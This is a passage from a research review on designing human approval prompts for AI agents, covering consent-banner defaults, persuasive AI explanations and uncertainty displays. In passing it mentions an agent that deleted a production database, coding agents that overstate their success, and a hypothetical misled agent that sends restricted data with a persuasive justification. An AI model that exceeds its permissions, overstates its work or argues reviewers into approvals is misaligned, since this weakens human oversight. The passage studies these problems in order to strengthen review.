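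Graßl and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 255 new participants, using the same design techniques to favour refusal. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusing, and hiding "Agree" behind "Manage options" multiplied them by about two and a half. Someone who would otherwise refuse half the time would refuse about 67% and 71% of the time, respectively, under these designs. Colour again had no clear effect. Overall, participants agreed 53.2% of the time, and 36% of them changed their answer between sites.

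Participants may not have thought more carefully about these refusals than about their earlier agreements. When they later saw the requests again, they misremembered 15.3% of their answers, compared with 2.6% in the first experiment. Some had probably refused without noticing, because they pressed the button that usually means yes. A prompt that preselects "Decline" could likewise lower the unsafe approval rate without reviewers examining actions more carefully.

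A field experiment gives better evidence on the original question. For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited people in the United States to install a browser extension that randomly varied consent banners across thousands of websites. The extension carried out people's choices wherever it could, so their answers usually had real consequences. The paper's January 2026 version reports that 65% of participants accepted all cookies on a neutral banner when the researchers sent them to particular websites, and 61% did so in their own browsing over a week.

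Putting "Reject all" behind an extra click reduced rejections by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned websites and by 9.4 points in ordinary browsing. The second figure may be lower because people browsing for themselves often closed the banner without answering, so fewer of them rejected to begin with. These results confirm that people outside a small student sample also refuse less often when the option is hidden. The figures are not directly comparable with those of Nouwens and colleagues, because a person who no longer rejects may close the banner or customise the settings instead of accepting.

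Farronato and colleagues also varied how often banners appeared, at most once every ten minutes for half of the participants and once an hour for the others. They found no significant difference in consent choices. Agents can ask for approval far more often, so the result is weak evidence about the fatigue that dozens of prompts in one task might cause.

### Colour, preselection and carry-over

The evidence that button colour raises approval is weaker than the evidence that hiding the refusal option does. Colour made no clear difference in either of Graßl and colleagues' experiments. In the field experiment, greying out an option had little or no effect, and putting "Accept all" at the top of the list raised consent by at most 3.8 points.

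The main contrary result comes from a French study, *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024), which randomly assigned 3,947 people to one of six banners on mock shopping websites. Highlighting the decline button substantially affected their decisions. The study was much larger than Graßl and colleagues', so it would be premature to dismiss colour altogether. But this finding concerns a highlight that favours refusal, which may stand out because websites seldom use one.

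Two other banners in the same experiment had a stronger effect. One replaced the usual labels with "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked", and the other used traffic-light colours and symbols. The new labels work partly by giving people a reason to choose, since they describe what each answer does. An agent prompt could likewise replace "Approve" with "Send 340 invoice rows outside the company". The traffic-light colours are closer to pressure, because they were the same for every website.

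The largest reported effect of preselection comes from a 2019 study by Utz and colleagues. Acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were preselected, according to a summary by Nouwens and colleagues. The difference is probably so large because few people will tick optional boxes one by one. The result is a poor guide to a prompt with two buttons, where changing the preselected answer takes a single keystroke.

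Bielova and colleagues also tested whether a banner's design affects later choices. Participants saw their assigned banner on two websites and then a neutral banner on a third. The earlier design still influenced their choice there. In an agent product, a few prompts that favour approval could therefore affect answers to later neutral prompts.

This carry-over may also have affected the earlier experiments, because Nouwens and colleagues and Graßl and colleagues showed each participant several designs. If people carried a habit from one design to the next, the measured differences between designs would be too small. This is another possible reason why Graßl and colleagues found so little at first.

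### How much to trust research on nudges

The banner studies belong to a much larger literature on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. *When and why defaults influence decisions*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, pooled experiments on preselected options. The pooled average will be too high if experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published.

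Maier and colleagues raised this objection against nudge research as a whole in a 2022 paper, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. The objection is serious, but it does not show that every nudge fails. The research covers interventions as different as reminders, labels and preselected boxes, and an average across all of them can hide some that work well. Corrections for publication bias also rely on assumptions about unpublished studies.

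The evidence that hiding the refusal option raises approval is less exposed to this problem than most. Graßl and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and published a null result, and the field experiment reports little or no effect from colour and order, as well as a large effect from obstruction. The effect of hiding refusal also has an obvious explanation, since people can't easily choose an option they don't see. Its size is uncertain, and the small study by Nouwens and colleagues is the most likely to overstate it.

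### What agent products offer

The hands-on tests by Michael and Roesner in May and June 2026 show how differently agents handle the scope of a permission:

| Agent | What the user can choose | How long the choice lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Until the user changes the setting |
| Claude Cowork | Whether to grant access to a folder | For that session, including after the user reopens it |
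| ChatGPT, chat mode | Whether to approve each action that needs permission | One action |
| Codex | Whether an automatic reviewer may answer in the user's place (off at first) | The current session, for all tools |

ChatGPT's chat mode is the only one of the four without standing permissions. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve its actions in advance or to turn the prompts off. This avoids clicks that approve too much, but it interrupts the user most often. Codex goes to the other extreme once the user turns on its automatic reviewer, because the user can't turn it on for reading files and leave it off for sending email.

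The Claude chatbot's "Blocked" setting is a standing refusal, which the prompts described in the first section lacked. But the setting is blunt, because a user who wants to be sure the chatbot never drafts an email unasked has to give up the email-drafting tool entirely.

A reviewer can read Claude Cowork's prompt for deleting files and still misjudge how long the permission lasts. Its warning led Michael and Roesner to expect that starting a new task would end the permission. Old sessions keep their access, so a reviewer who relied on the warning would have approved more than they intended.

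Michael and Roesner do not record which button is selected when each prompt opens or which key accepts it. A preselected "yes" is visible only in the prompt, so a product's settings menu can look balanced while its prompts make approval easier. Anyone comparing products would need to test the prompts with a keyboard, and again after updates.

Wang and colleagues warn that standing permissions tend to grow over time, since few products let users narrow them. They cite the coding service Replit, whose agent deleted a production database in July 2025. They trace the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live data during development work. The case shows that an overly broad permission can do harm, but it isn't evidence about approval buttons, because the fault lay in how the agent's environment was set up.

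Some defaults take effect before any prompt appears. Wang and colleagues contrast Aider, a coding agent that has no sandbox (a restricted environment that limits the damage an agent can do), with Codex, which runs in a container cut off from the network. The two give very different protection to a user who never opens the settings. But an agent without network access can't do some legitimate work, and people may respond by granting it more access than the task needs.

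### Where the comparison with cookie banners breaks down

Visitors usually lose nothing by refusing cookies. In Graßl and colleagues' experiments, the news site opened whatever the participant answered. Refusing an agent's action may leave a task the reviewer wanted done, such as reconciling invoices, unfinished. This should make people more willing to approve than the cookie banner studies suggest, even on a neutral screen.

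Refusing cookies is somewhat like refusing an agent's request, because many people believe that it too has consequences. Bielova and colleagues cite a finding by Utz and colleagues that 48% of users thought declining on a neutral banner would block or break the website. Participants in the study by Nouwens and colleagues said they accepted because of the same worry and because they wanted to reach the site quickly. An agent's user has the same motives for approving, and they are better justified.

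A second difference is that cookie banners ask much the same question every time, and the right answer depends on the visitor's preferences. Because there is no agreed set of requests that everyone should refuse, the banner experiments can measure how far a design moves people towards yes, but not whether it makes them worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. A hidden "Decline" button might affect only the criterion, or it might also reduce sensitivity if reviewers who see no way to refuse stop looking for reasons to.

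Agents' actions also vary much more in the harm they can do than cookie choices do, which changes what a good default is. Farronato and colleagues estimate that, if a banner must appear on every website, the best design for consumers shows all options equally and treats closing the banner as acceptance. Most of their participants preferred to accept, so that default saves them some trouble, and a wrong guess about one website does limited damage.

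The same reasoning can fail badly for an agent. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe, a wrong refusal wastes a minute, and a wrong approval takes ten hours to repair. Approving every request would waste an average of six minutes per request, while refusing every request would waste just under one. Approval would be the worse default even though 99% of the requests are safe. If a wrong approval took only ten minutes to repair, approval would be the better default.

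This suggests matching the default to the action, for example by preselecting "Decline" for payments and permanent deletions and nothing for ordinary edits. The default would then signal how risky an action is, but only if the software sorted actions correctly. If it classed the email with report.csv as routine, the absence of a preselected "Decline" could wrongly reassure the reviewer.

The banner experiments make it likely that unequal effort also raises approval of agents' actions, but we can't tell from them by how much. The two agent experiments with the most detailed results don't isolate the effect of a preselected button or an extra step to refuse, because Hossain and colleagues varied the information on the prompt and Yan varied which actions led to a prompt.

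## Do confident explanations improve review or only win agreement?

Some approval prompts include the agent's explanation of why an action is necessary. Experiments on AI advice suggest that explanations make people more likely to agree, whether or not the advice is right. The explanations that helped people catch mistakes were mainly those that made the mistakes easy to see.

Participants in these experiments solved puzzles, classified reviews or screened proposals with help from an AI system. None of the experiments used an agent's approval prompt. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) raises the same problem with oversight research in general, where controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks.

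### Recommendation, justification and evidence

An agent can give the reviewer three kinds of material with a request. In the case of the outside auditor, they might look like this:

- Recommendation: "Approve sending report.csv to the auditor."
- Justification: "The auditor needs this file to finish the reconciliation, and it contains only what you agreed to share."
- Evidence: the contents of report.csv, the log entry that records where the rows came from, and the user's instruction to send summary totals only.

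The justification includes a factual claim, but a misled agent could make the same claim about a file full of raw invoice rows, and a reviewer would have to check the evidence to notice the problem.

People tend to read fluency, certainty and detail as signs that an explanation is correct. This is sensible among colleagues, because someone who explains a decision clearly has usually thought about it, someone who is unsure often says so, and someone who mentions a duplicate line in a particular invoice has probably opened it. A language model can write fluent, certain and detailed text without having done any of this, and its explanation may not describe how it reached its decision. Wang (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that when a model explains a person's choice, a plausible rationale is not evidence of what produced that choice.

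Advice can make people more certain even when they already have good reason to be unsure. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments by the psychologist Valerio Capraro and colleagues in which people answered questions about small visual details in films. The researchers picked questions that the AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6%. Across the experiments, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it.

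The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its choice of questions means it can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. But "I can't tell" is sometimes a reviewer's most useful conclusion, and AI advice almost eliminated that answer in these experiments.

### When explanations persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people decide when to trust an AI system. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

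Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. If the AI had been much more accurate, anything that increased agreement would also have increased accuracy, and an explanation that merely persuaded people would have looked helpful. They found this problem in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations.

Every participant with AI help saw the AI's answer and a confidence figure, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For the LSAT questions, it was a short written argument. The researchers took the arguments for correct answers from a test preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone. A participant could therefore read an equally polished argument for a right or a wrong answer, as a reviewer might when reading an agent's justification.

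Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights supported the answer. For the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In an approval prompt, that pattern would mean a higher criterion with little or no gain in sensitivity.

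On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on this task were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on the AI less. Participants also found out after every answer whether they were right. People who approve agents' actions rarely get such quick feedback, since an email that breaks a restriction may cause no visible trouble for weeks.

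### When explanations expose mistakes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which explanations did help. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

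Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, this route crossed a wall. The highlight made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance because following a coloured line was much easier than solving the maze.

The same route written out as "left, up, right" did not help. At every level of difficulty, an exploratory comparison found no difference between the written directions and no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the highlight, but people had to trace each step on the maze themselves.

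Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the mistakes even more obvious by changing the colour of the route after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. With so few people, the true rate could easily be above zero, but the result suggests that people seldom follow advice they can see is wrong.

Whenever the AI gave a wrong answer in these mazes, its explanation showed a visibly impossible route. A language model's justification may not reveal a mistake this way. The maze results therefore support showing reviewers evidence that looks different when something is wrong, such as the contents of report.csv, but not adding a paragraph in which the agent vouches for the file.

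### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain both sets of results by proposing that people weigh effort against benefit. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. Judging a written argument about a logic question takes about as much work as answering the question, so people gain little by checking it.

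The idea is easier to apply to approval prompts with a simple formula. Suppose a reviewer will approve an action unless a check reveals a problem. Checking is then worthwhile if

q × s × D > k

A check is worth doing if it saves more time than it takes, on average. Suppose a reviewer thinks an action has a 2% chance of being unsafe, a check would reveal the problem 80% of the time, and refusing the action would then avoid five hours of repairs. The expected saving from checking is 4.8 minutes (2% × 80% × 300 minutes). A reviewer who has to trace rows through a log for 15 minutes will sensibly skip the check. If a link leads straight to the rows and the check takes one minute, it is worth doing.

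A fluent assurance leaves k unchanged but can lower q. If it persuades the reviewer that the chance of a problem is 0.2%, the expected benefit drops to about half a minute, and even the one-minute check no longer seems worthwhile. The maze experiments did not test this effect, because Vasconcelos and colleagues designed them to keep differences in trust from influencing the results. But the effect would explain why a justification can do harm even when the evidence is one click away.

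Reviewers can also do the task themselves, without the AI's help. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people who were supposed to oversee an AI system that graded tests mostly began by grading the tests themselves and comparing the results. That is a thorough check, but a user who redoes every step of an agent's task saves no work by using the agent.

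The benefit of checking also affects overreliance. In another maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants either one cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and overreliance was lower with the larger bonus. Reliable agents weaken the incentive to check, because checks seldom find errors. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that careful oversight may become harder and more expensive for organisations to motivate as AI systems improve.

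Some people avoid explanations for reasons other than effort. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) reports an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers. They often chose not to see why an AI system rated one applicant riskier than another, although the explanation might have shown that race or gender affected the rating. They were more likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid.

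An agent's user may have a similar motive not to look closely at report.csv, because doing so could reveal a problem that delays the task. A prompt that puts the decisive fact behind a link therefore works only if the reviewer wants to find it.

### An explanation that removed the benefit of advice

The Bansal and Vasconcelos studies used explanations written by people, taken from simple models or generated by a program. A field experiment at an innovation competition run through MIT Solve tested explanations written by a language model. According to *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier version of the study, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 entries to a global health challenge. Some worked alone, some received GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and others received the recommendation with a written rationale.

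The researchers compared the screeners' decisions with those of four experts. Recommendations brought the decisions closer to the experts' judgement only when they came without a rationale, according to the 2026 version of the paper as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. The researchers conclude that the rationales discouraged "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice, because people read persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

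The rationales had their strongest effect when the AI recommended rejection. Screeners who read them rejected more weak entries but also substantially more entries that the experts wanted to advance. This barely shows in overall agreement with the AI. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* gives agreement of roughly 75% with and without a rationale, compared with 54% among people who never saw the AI's advice. The harm seems to come more from which recommendations people followed than from how often they followed them.

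The experts' verdicts are an imperfect standard, because nobody knows which of these early-stage projects would have succeeded. The press accounts also omit the size of the increase in wrong rejections. The comparison is still useful for prompt design because both groups received recommendations from the same model, so the rationale is probably why one group lost the benefit.

In one study, explanations led to more rejections, but they did so by pushing people towards the AI's recommendation, whatever it was. The same effect could make people approve too many of an agent's requests. Suppose an explanation raises agreement by ten percentage points for every kind of advice. If an adviser recommends approving 50 of 100 requests and refusing the other 50, the explanation adds five approvals and five refusals, and the approval rate stays the same. But an agent asks permission only for actions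 it has already chosen, so out of 100 requests, all ten extra agreements are approvals.

The size of this effect may differ for agents. Okoone reports that the researchers link the stronger response to rejections with negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejecting an entry also preserved the status quo and was easier to justify. An agent's argument for acting lacks these advantages, so it may persuade people less. But the reviewer often wants the task done, and APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* reports that the screeners also accepted the AI's approval of entries the experts thought poor.

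The same reasoning applies to prompts that explain why an action is risky, as Gemini CLI's do. A fluent warning could simply make people refuse more often, whether or not the action is safe, which may be worthwhile when the action is a permanent deletion.

### Other experiments with language models

In newer experiments, written explanations generally increased reliance more than accuracy, though some of the results are weak. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. According to the abstract reproduced by ScienceToStartup, none of them meaningfully improved accuracy over the AI's prediction alone, but there was evidence that they increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions.

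An exploratory analysis in the same study suggested that the more persuasive explanations also made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. If this result holds up, persuasive text can reduce sensitivity as well as raise the criterion. Reviewers could offset a higher criterion by being more cautious, but they would need better information to recover lost sensitivity.

In a study by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave a number for its confidence instead. The first version of the paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". The revised version of August 2026 keeps the percentages but reports that the differences between the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055),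 and concludes that no single kind works for every task. The result fits the other experiments, but the size of the gap is not established.

Expertise protects people from being swayed by plausible explanations in some settings. In a dermatology study reported by Digital Health Insights, a language model's explanations convinced people without medical training, even when the explanations relied on unclear features of the skin. Clinicians were much harder to persuade and more often used the explanations to question their own decisions. But in the innovation experiment, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues found that rationales influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise (*The Narrative AI Advantage?*).

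One likely reason for the difference is that a clinician can compare an explanation with the image, while even an expert has little to compare with a prediction about an untested idea. A programmer reviewing a command is closer to the clinician's position, but a non-programmer can rely only on the agent's assurance that the command is safe.

Plain prose can also help reviewers understand a proposed action. The 2026 study of persuasive explanations cites work by Martens and colleagues (2025), who turned scores showing how much each factor influenced a prediction into short stories. Readers tended to understand the model's reasoning much better, but the stories did not affect whether they agreed with its predictions. Translating "rm -r ./invoices" into "Delete the invoices folder and everything in it" could help a reviewer in the same way. The translation describes the action instead of arguing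 for approval, and software can check it against the command.

### Why large mistakes can go uncorrected

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether reviewers at least catch the worst mistakes. Participants in Switzerland, most of them students, predicted how American high school students ranked in a national maths test. They had nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject, and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person.

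Of the 292 participants, 184 could change the recommendation, which the researchers had already filled in. They changed it 63% of the time, but their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 among participants who had to accept the recommendation unchanged.

They also corrected large errors less often than small ones:

| Error in the recommendation | How often people changed it | Average size of a change |
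|---|---|---|
| Less than 26 percentiles | 64% | 11.3 percentiles |
| 26 percentiles or more | 60% | 9.6 percentiles |

The difference of four percentage points is small. The lack of larger corrections for larger errors is more worrying, because a safeguard against serious mistakes should correct large errors more. The pattern was similar for advice from the model and from other people, although participants who made a change moved further from a person's advice than from the model's.

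The model's recommendations were badly wrong when a student did much better or worse than the profile suggested, but participants could not see this on the screen. They had the same information as the model and received no feedback, so this result does not show that people ignore large errors they can see. In the mazes, by contrast, people rejected every wrong suggestion when a change of colour exposed the mistake.

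An agent's most harmful actions can be hard to recognise if the prompt shows only a file name. Asking reviewers to be more careful with serious cases won't help unless the prompt shows which cases are serious.

### What to put on the prompt

The evidence supports three changes to approval prompts, though not equally well. For the email to the auditor, a prompt could show this:

- You asked: "Send the auditor summary totals only."
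- This action: email report.csv to the auditor, outside the company.
- File contents: 340 invoice rows, copied from the supplier records. The row count opens the file and the source opens the matching log entry.
- Agent's reason, not checked: "The auditor needs the full rows to complete the reconciliation."

The approval prompt should quote the user's request. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved fewer unsafe actions when the prompt showed the user's restriction and the full log as well as the exact arguments. The researchers added both at once, so the improvement may be due more to the log than to the restriction. Quoting the request also prevents the agent from restating it in a way that fits the proposed action.

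Such restatements matter because a summary can lead to a different decision from the text it replaces. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports a study in which chatbots changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases. In an experiment with 70 people, those who read the original reviews said they would buy the product 52% of the time, compared with 84% for those who read AI summaries. These figures don't carry over to approval rates, because they measure stated intentions and the reviews were strongly positive or strongly negative.

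Each factual claim should link to the exact record that supports it, because a link to a 2,000-line log hardly makes checking easier. The most important fact should be visible without a click, since a reviewer who wants the task finished may never open the link. Software outside the agent should count the rows and look up their source. Otherwise, a misled agent could supply both a false claim and false support for it. The maze experiments are good evidence that easier checking helps, but it helps only if the record shows the problem.

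The screen should show the agent's argument for approval separately from these facts and label who wrote it. The innovation experiment suggests that reviewers may do better without such an argument, but it did not test a separate or labelled one. Removing the argument would also hide useful clues. In the example, the agent's reason openly contradicts the user's request, which gives a reviewer who reads both together further grounds to refuse.

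## Does showing uncertainty help reviewers refuse the right actions?

An agent could tell the reviewer where it might be wrong instead of arguing for its action. In several experiments, when AI systems expressed doubt, people accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones. The benefit depended on whether the systems expressed doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong and whether people could check those answers. A confidence score also doesn't show how much harm a mistake would do, which can matter more than the score.

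### Four kinds of doubt

Before an agent emails report.csv to the auditor, at least four things might be uncertain:

- What the user wants: "summary totals" may or may not allow a subtotal for each supplier.
- The facts: the address in the contacts list may no longer belong to the auditor.
- The effects: the auditor's system may automatically forward the file to other people.
- Missing records: no log shows where the rows in the file came from.

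Each of these uncertainties calls for a different response. Only the user can settle what "summary totals" means, so the agent should ask. The agent can look up the address itself. It may be unable to find out what the auditor's system does, but it could send a link that the user can later withdraw. If nobody logged where the rows came from, the model can't recover the source by reasoning further, so the prompt should mark it as unknown. A reviewer who sees only a single figure such as "90% confident" can't tell which of these problems they face.

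The figure may also measure something other than what the reviewer has to judge. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to estimate at each step whether the whole attempt will reach its goal, not whether the current step is correct. Such an estimate can help decide when to involve a person. On an approval prompt it could mislead the reviewer, because sending the auditor raw invoice rows might well get the reconciliation finished even if the reviewer should refuse it.

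Models' reported uncertainty also reflects some causes of error better than others. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system picks it out of 24. As descriptions went from very specific to vague, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the models reported more uncertainty. When similar pieces were available, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but reported uncertainty barely changed. An agent choosing between two versions of report.csv could pick the wrong one and report no doubt.

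### What calibration promises

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often things turn out well. Of the actions given 90% confidence, about 90% should prove acceptable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) writes this as

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

Here c is the reported confidence, Y is 1 if the prediction proves correct, and the equation must hold for every value p that the system reports. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual success rate across the groups, weighted by group size. If 70 of 100 actions with 90% confidence prove acceptable, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

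A calibrated score doesn't necessarily help reviewers find the requests they should refuse. If 950 of 1,000 requests are acceptable, a prompt that shows "95%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but it gives reviewers no way to pick out the other 50. For that, the score also has to be higher for acceptable requests than for unsafe ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC therefore corresponds to sensitivity, while calibration determines whether a reviewer can take the percentage literally.

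### When 99% confidence is too low

Let h be the probability that an action is unsafe, B the benefit if an acceptable action runs, and L the loss if an unsafe one runs. If refusing brings neither benefit nor loss, approving is worth (1 − h)B − hL on average. The reviewer should refuse when this is negative, which happens when

h > B / (B + L)

Suppose a payment saves $50 of work if it is right and loses $10,000 if it is wrong. The reviewer should refuse if the chance of error is above 50/10,050, or about 0.5%. If the agent's confidence is 99% and well calibrated, the chance of error is 1%, twice the threshold. Approving would save $49.50 and lose $100 on average, so the reviewer should refuse. If a wrong payment would lose only $500, the threshold would be about 9%, and the reviewer should approve at the same 99% confidence.

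Reviewers can often check an action before deciding. By the earlier rule for when to check, a check that costs $5 of the reviewer's time and always reveals any problem is better than approving the $10,000 payment unchecked whenever h is above 0.05%, and better than refusing it outright whenever h is below 90%. Between those limits, the reviewer should check the payment at either 80% or 99% agent confidence. A precise confidence score matters most when checking is expensive or impossible.

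That precision is hard to establish. To be 95% sure that an agent's top score means a risk below 0.5%, a tester would need to check about 600 actions with that score and find none unsafe.

Users seem to take stakes into account on their own. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used the agent OpenClaw for five tasks. Their average preference for approving actions before the agent took them was 4.65 for drafting email, compared with 2.50 to 2.85 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks. The researchers attribute this to students' discomfort with irreversible actions. But the study had few participants and only one email task, so other features of that task could also explain the difference.

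### Hedging in words

The most detailed results on verbal hedging come from *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), in which 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but...").

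First-person hedging reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedging had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues separates the wrong AI answers from the correct ones:

| What people saw | Wrong AI answers accepted | Correct AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
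| Answers without hedges | 67.0% | 88.5% |
| Half with impersonal hedges | 59.9% | 88.7% |
| Half with first-person hedges | 52.2% | 90.2% |
| No AI answers (share who gave the same answer anyway) | 35.3% | 77.9% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was wrong. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. A search can confirm a correct answer or expose a wrong one, but a reviewer who can't open report.csv would not get this benefit.

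An AI system that is wrong half the time also gives people more reason to check than most agents do. Hedging removed only part of the harm, since people who never saw the AI's answers avoided far more of its mistakes than people who saw hedged ones.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the reader. In their experiments, 301 people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The models' internal probabilities separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the estimates of people who read the standard explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

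The gap narrowed when the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues calculated this afterwards by selecting the responses in which wording and confidence happened to match. People's own answers did not become more accurate, because most participants did not know enough to improve on the model's. This lack of improvement may matter less for approval prompts, where a reviewer who doubts an action can refuse it without knowing what the agent should have done instead.

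The wording an agent uses to express confidence strongly affects whether people rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". An agent that varies its phrasing for style could therefore change approval rates by accident. A product that expresses confidence in words needs a short, fixed list of user-tested phrases.

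### Scores and highlights

Numerical confidence scores are less ambiguous than words, but they do not reliably improve decisions. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that people accepted recommendations more often when the AI's confidence score was high. The scores did not improve people's decisions overall, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

More detailed uncertainty displays can have unwanted effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested 192 people on difficult medical questions, giving them AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. Word-level shading increased agreement with the AI. Scores for each step reduced people's use of web searches and source links, apparently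 because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays also differed in layout and in how the researchers calculated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause.

Highlighting works better when it marks likely mistakes than when it marks words the model gave a low probability. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short tasks with flawed AI-written code. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with the model's lowest-probability words highlighted, and one with highlights on the code that earlier participants had changed most often.

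Highlighting words that the model had given a low probability brought no benefit. A variable name may get a low probability merely because many other names would work. Similarly, an agent could give a low probability to the wording of an email and a high probability to a wrong address.

People worked faster with highlights based on earlier edits than with highlights on unlikely words. On average, their code passed 50% of the tests with edit-based highlights, 30% with unlikely words highlighted, and 38% with no highlights, but these differences were not statistically significant. The edit-based highlights also relied on edits from people who had already worked on the same three tasks, and an agent proposing a new action has no such record.

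### Doubt about an agent's moves

Poelitz and colleagues also ran the human experiment that most resembles an approval prompt. Their 210 participants read recorded conversations in which an AI system reported placing a puzzle piece, and judged whether it had placed the right one. When participants read the original messages and could not see the board, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and did no better than chance at telling correct placements from wrong ones (AUC 0.50).

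Another group read messages that described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt when the placement was wrong. They accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of correct ones, a d' of about 1.0. This is a best case, because the researchers knew which placements were wrong and added the doubt to those messages.

The benefit disappeared when the researchers placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which separated right from wrong placements with an AUC of only about 0.55. People deferred to the hedges without making better decisions, and the researchers warn that hedging on such a weak signal can do more harm than good. Randomly placed hedges helped in the medical experiment, perhaps because participants there could search for the answer, while participants in this one could not look at the board.

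### Overconfidence, ignored hedges and false reassurance

One objection to showing reviewers a model's confidence is that models estimate it badly. Moore's preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that current models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Coding agents can be much further off. According to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished work on 100 software tasks and predicted a 73% success rate, when the true rate was 35%. One reviewing agent gave a faulty patch a 92% chance of success, and another agent, told to look for faults, still gave it 85%.

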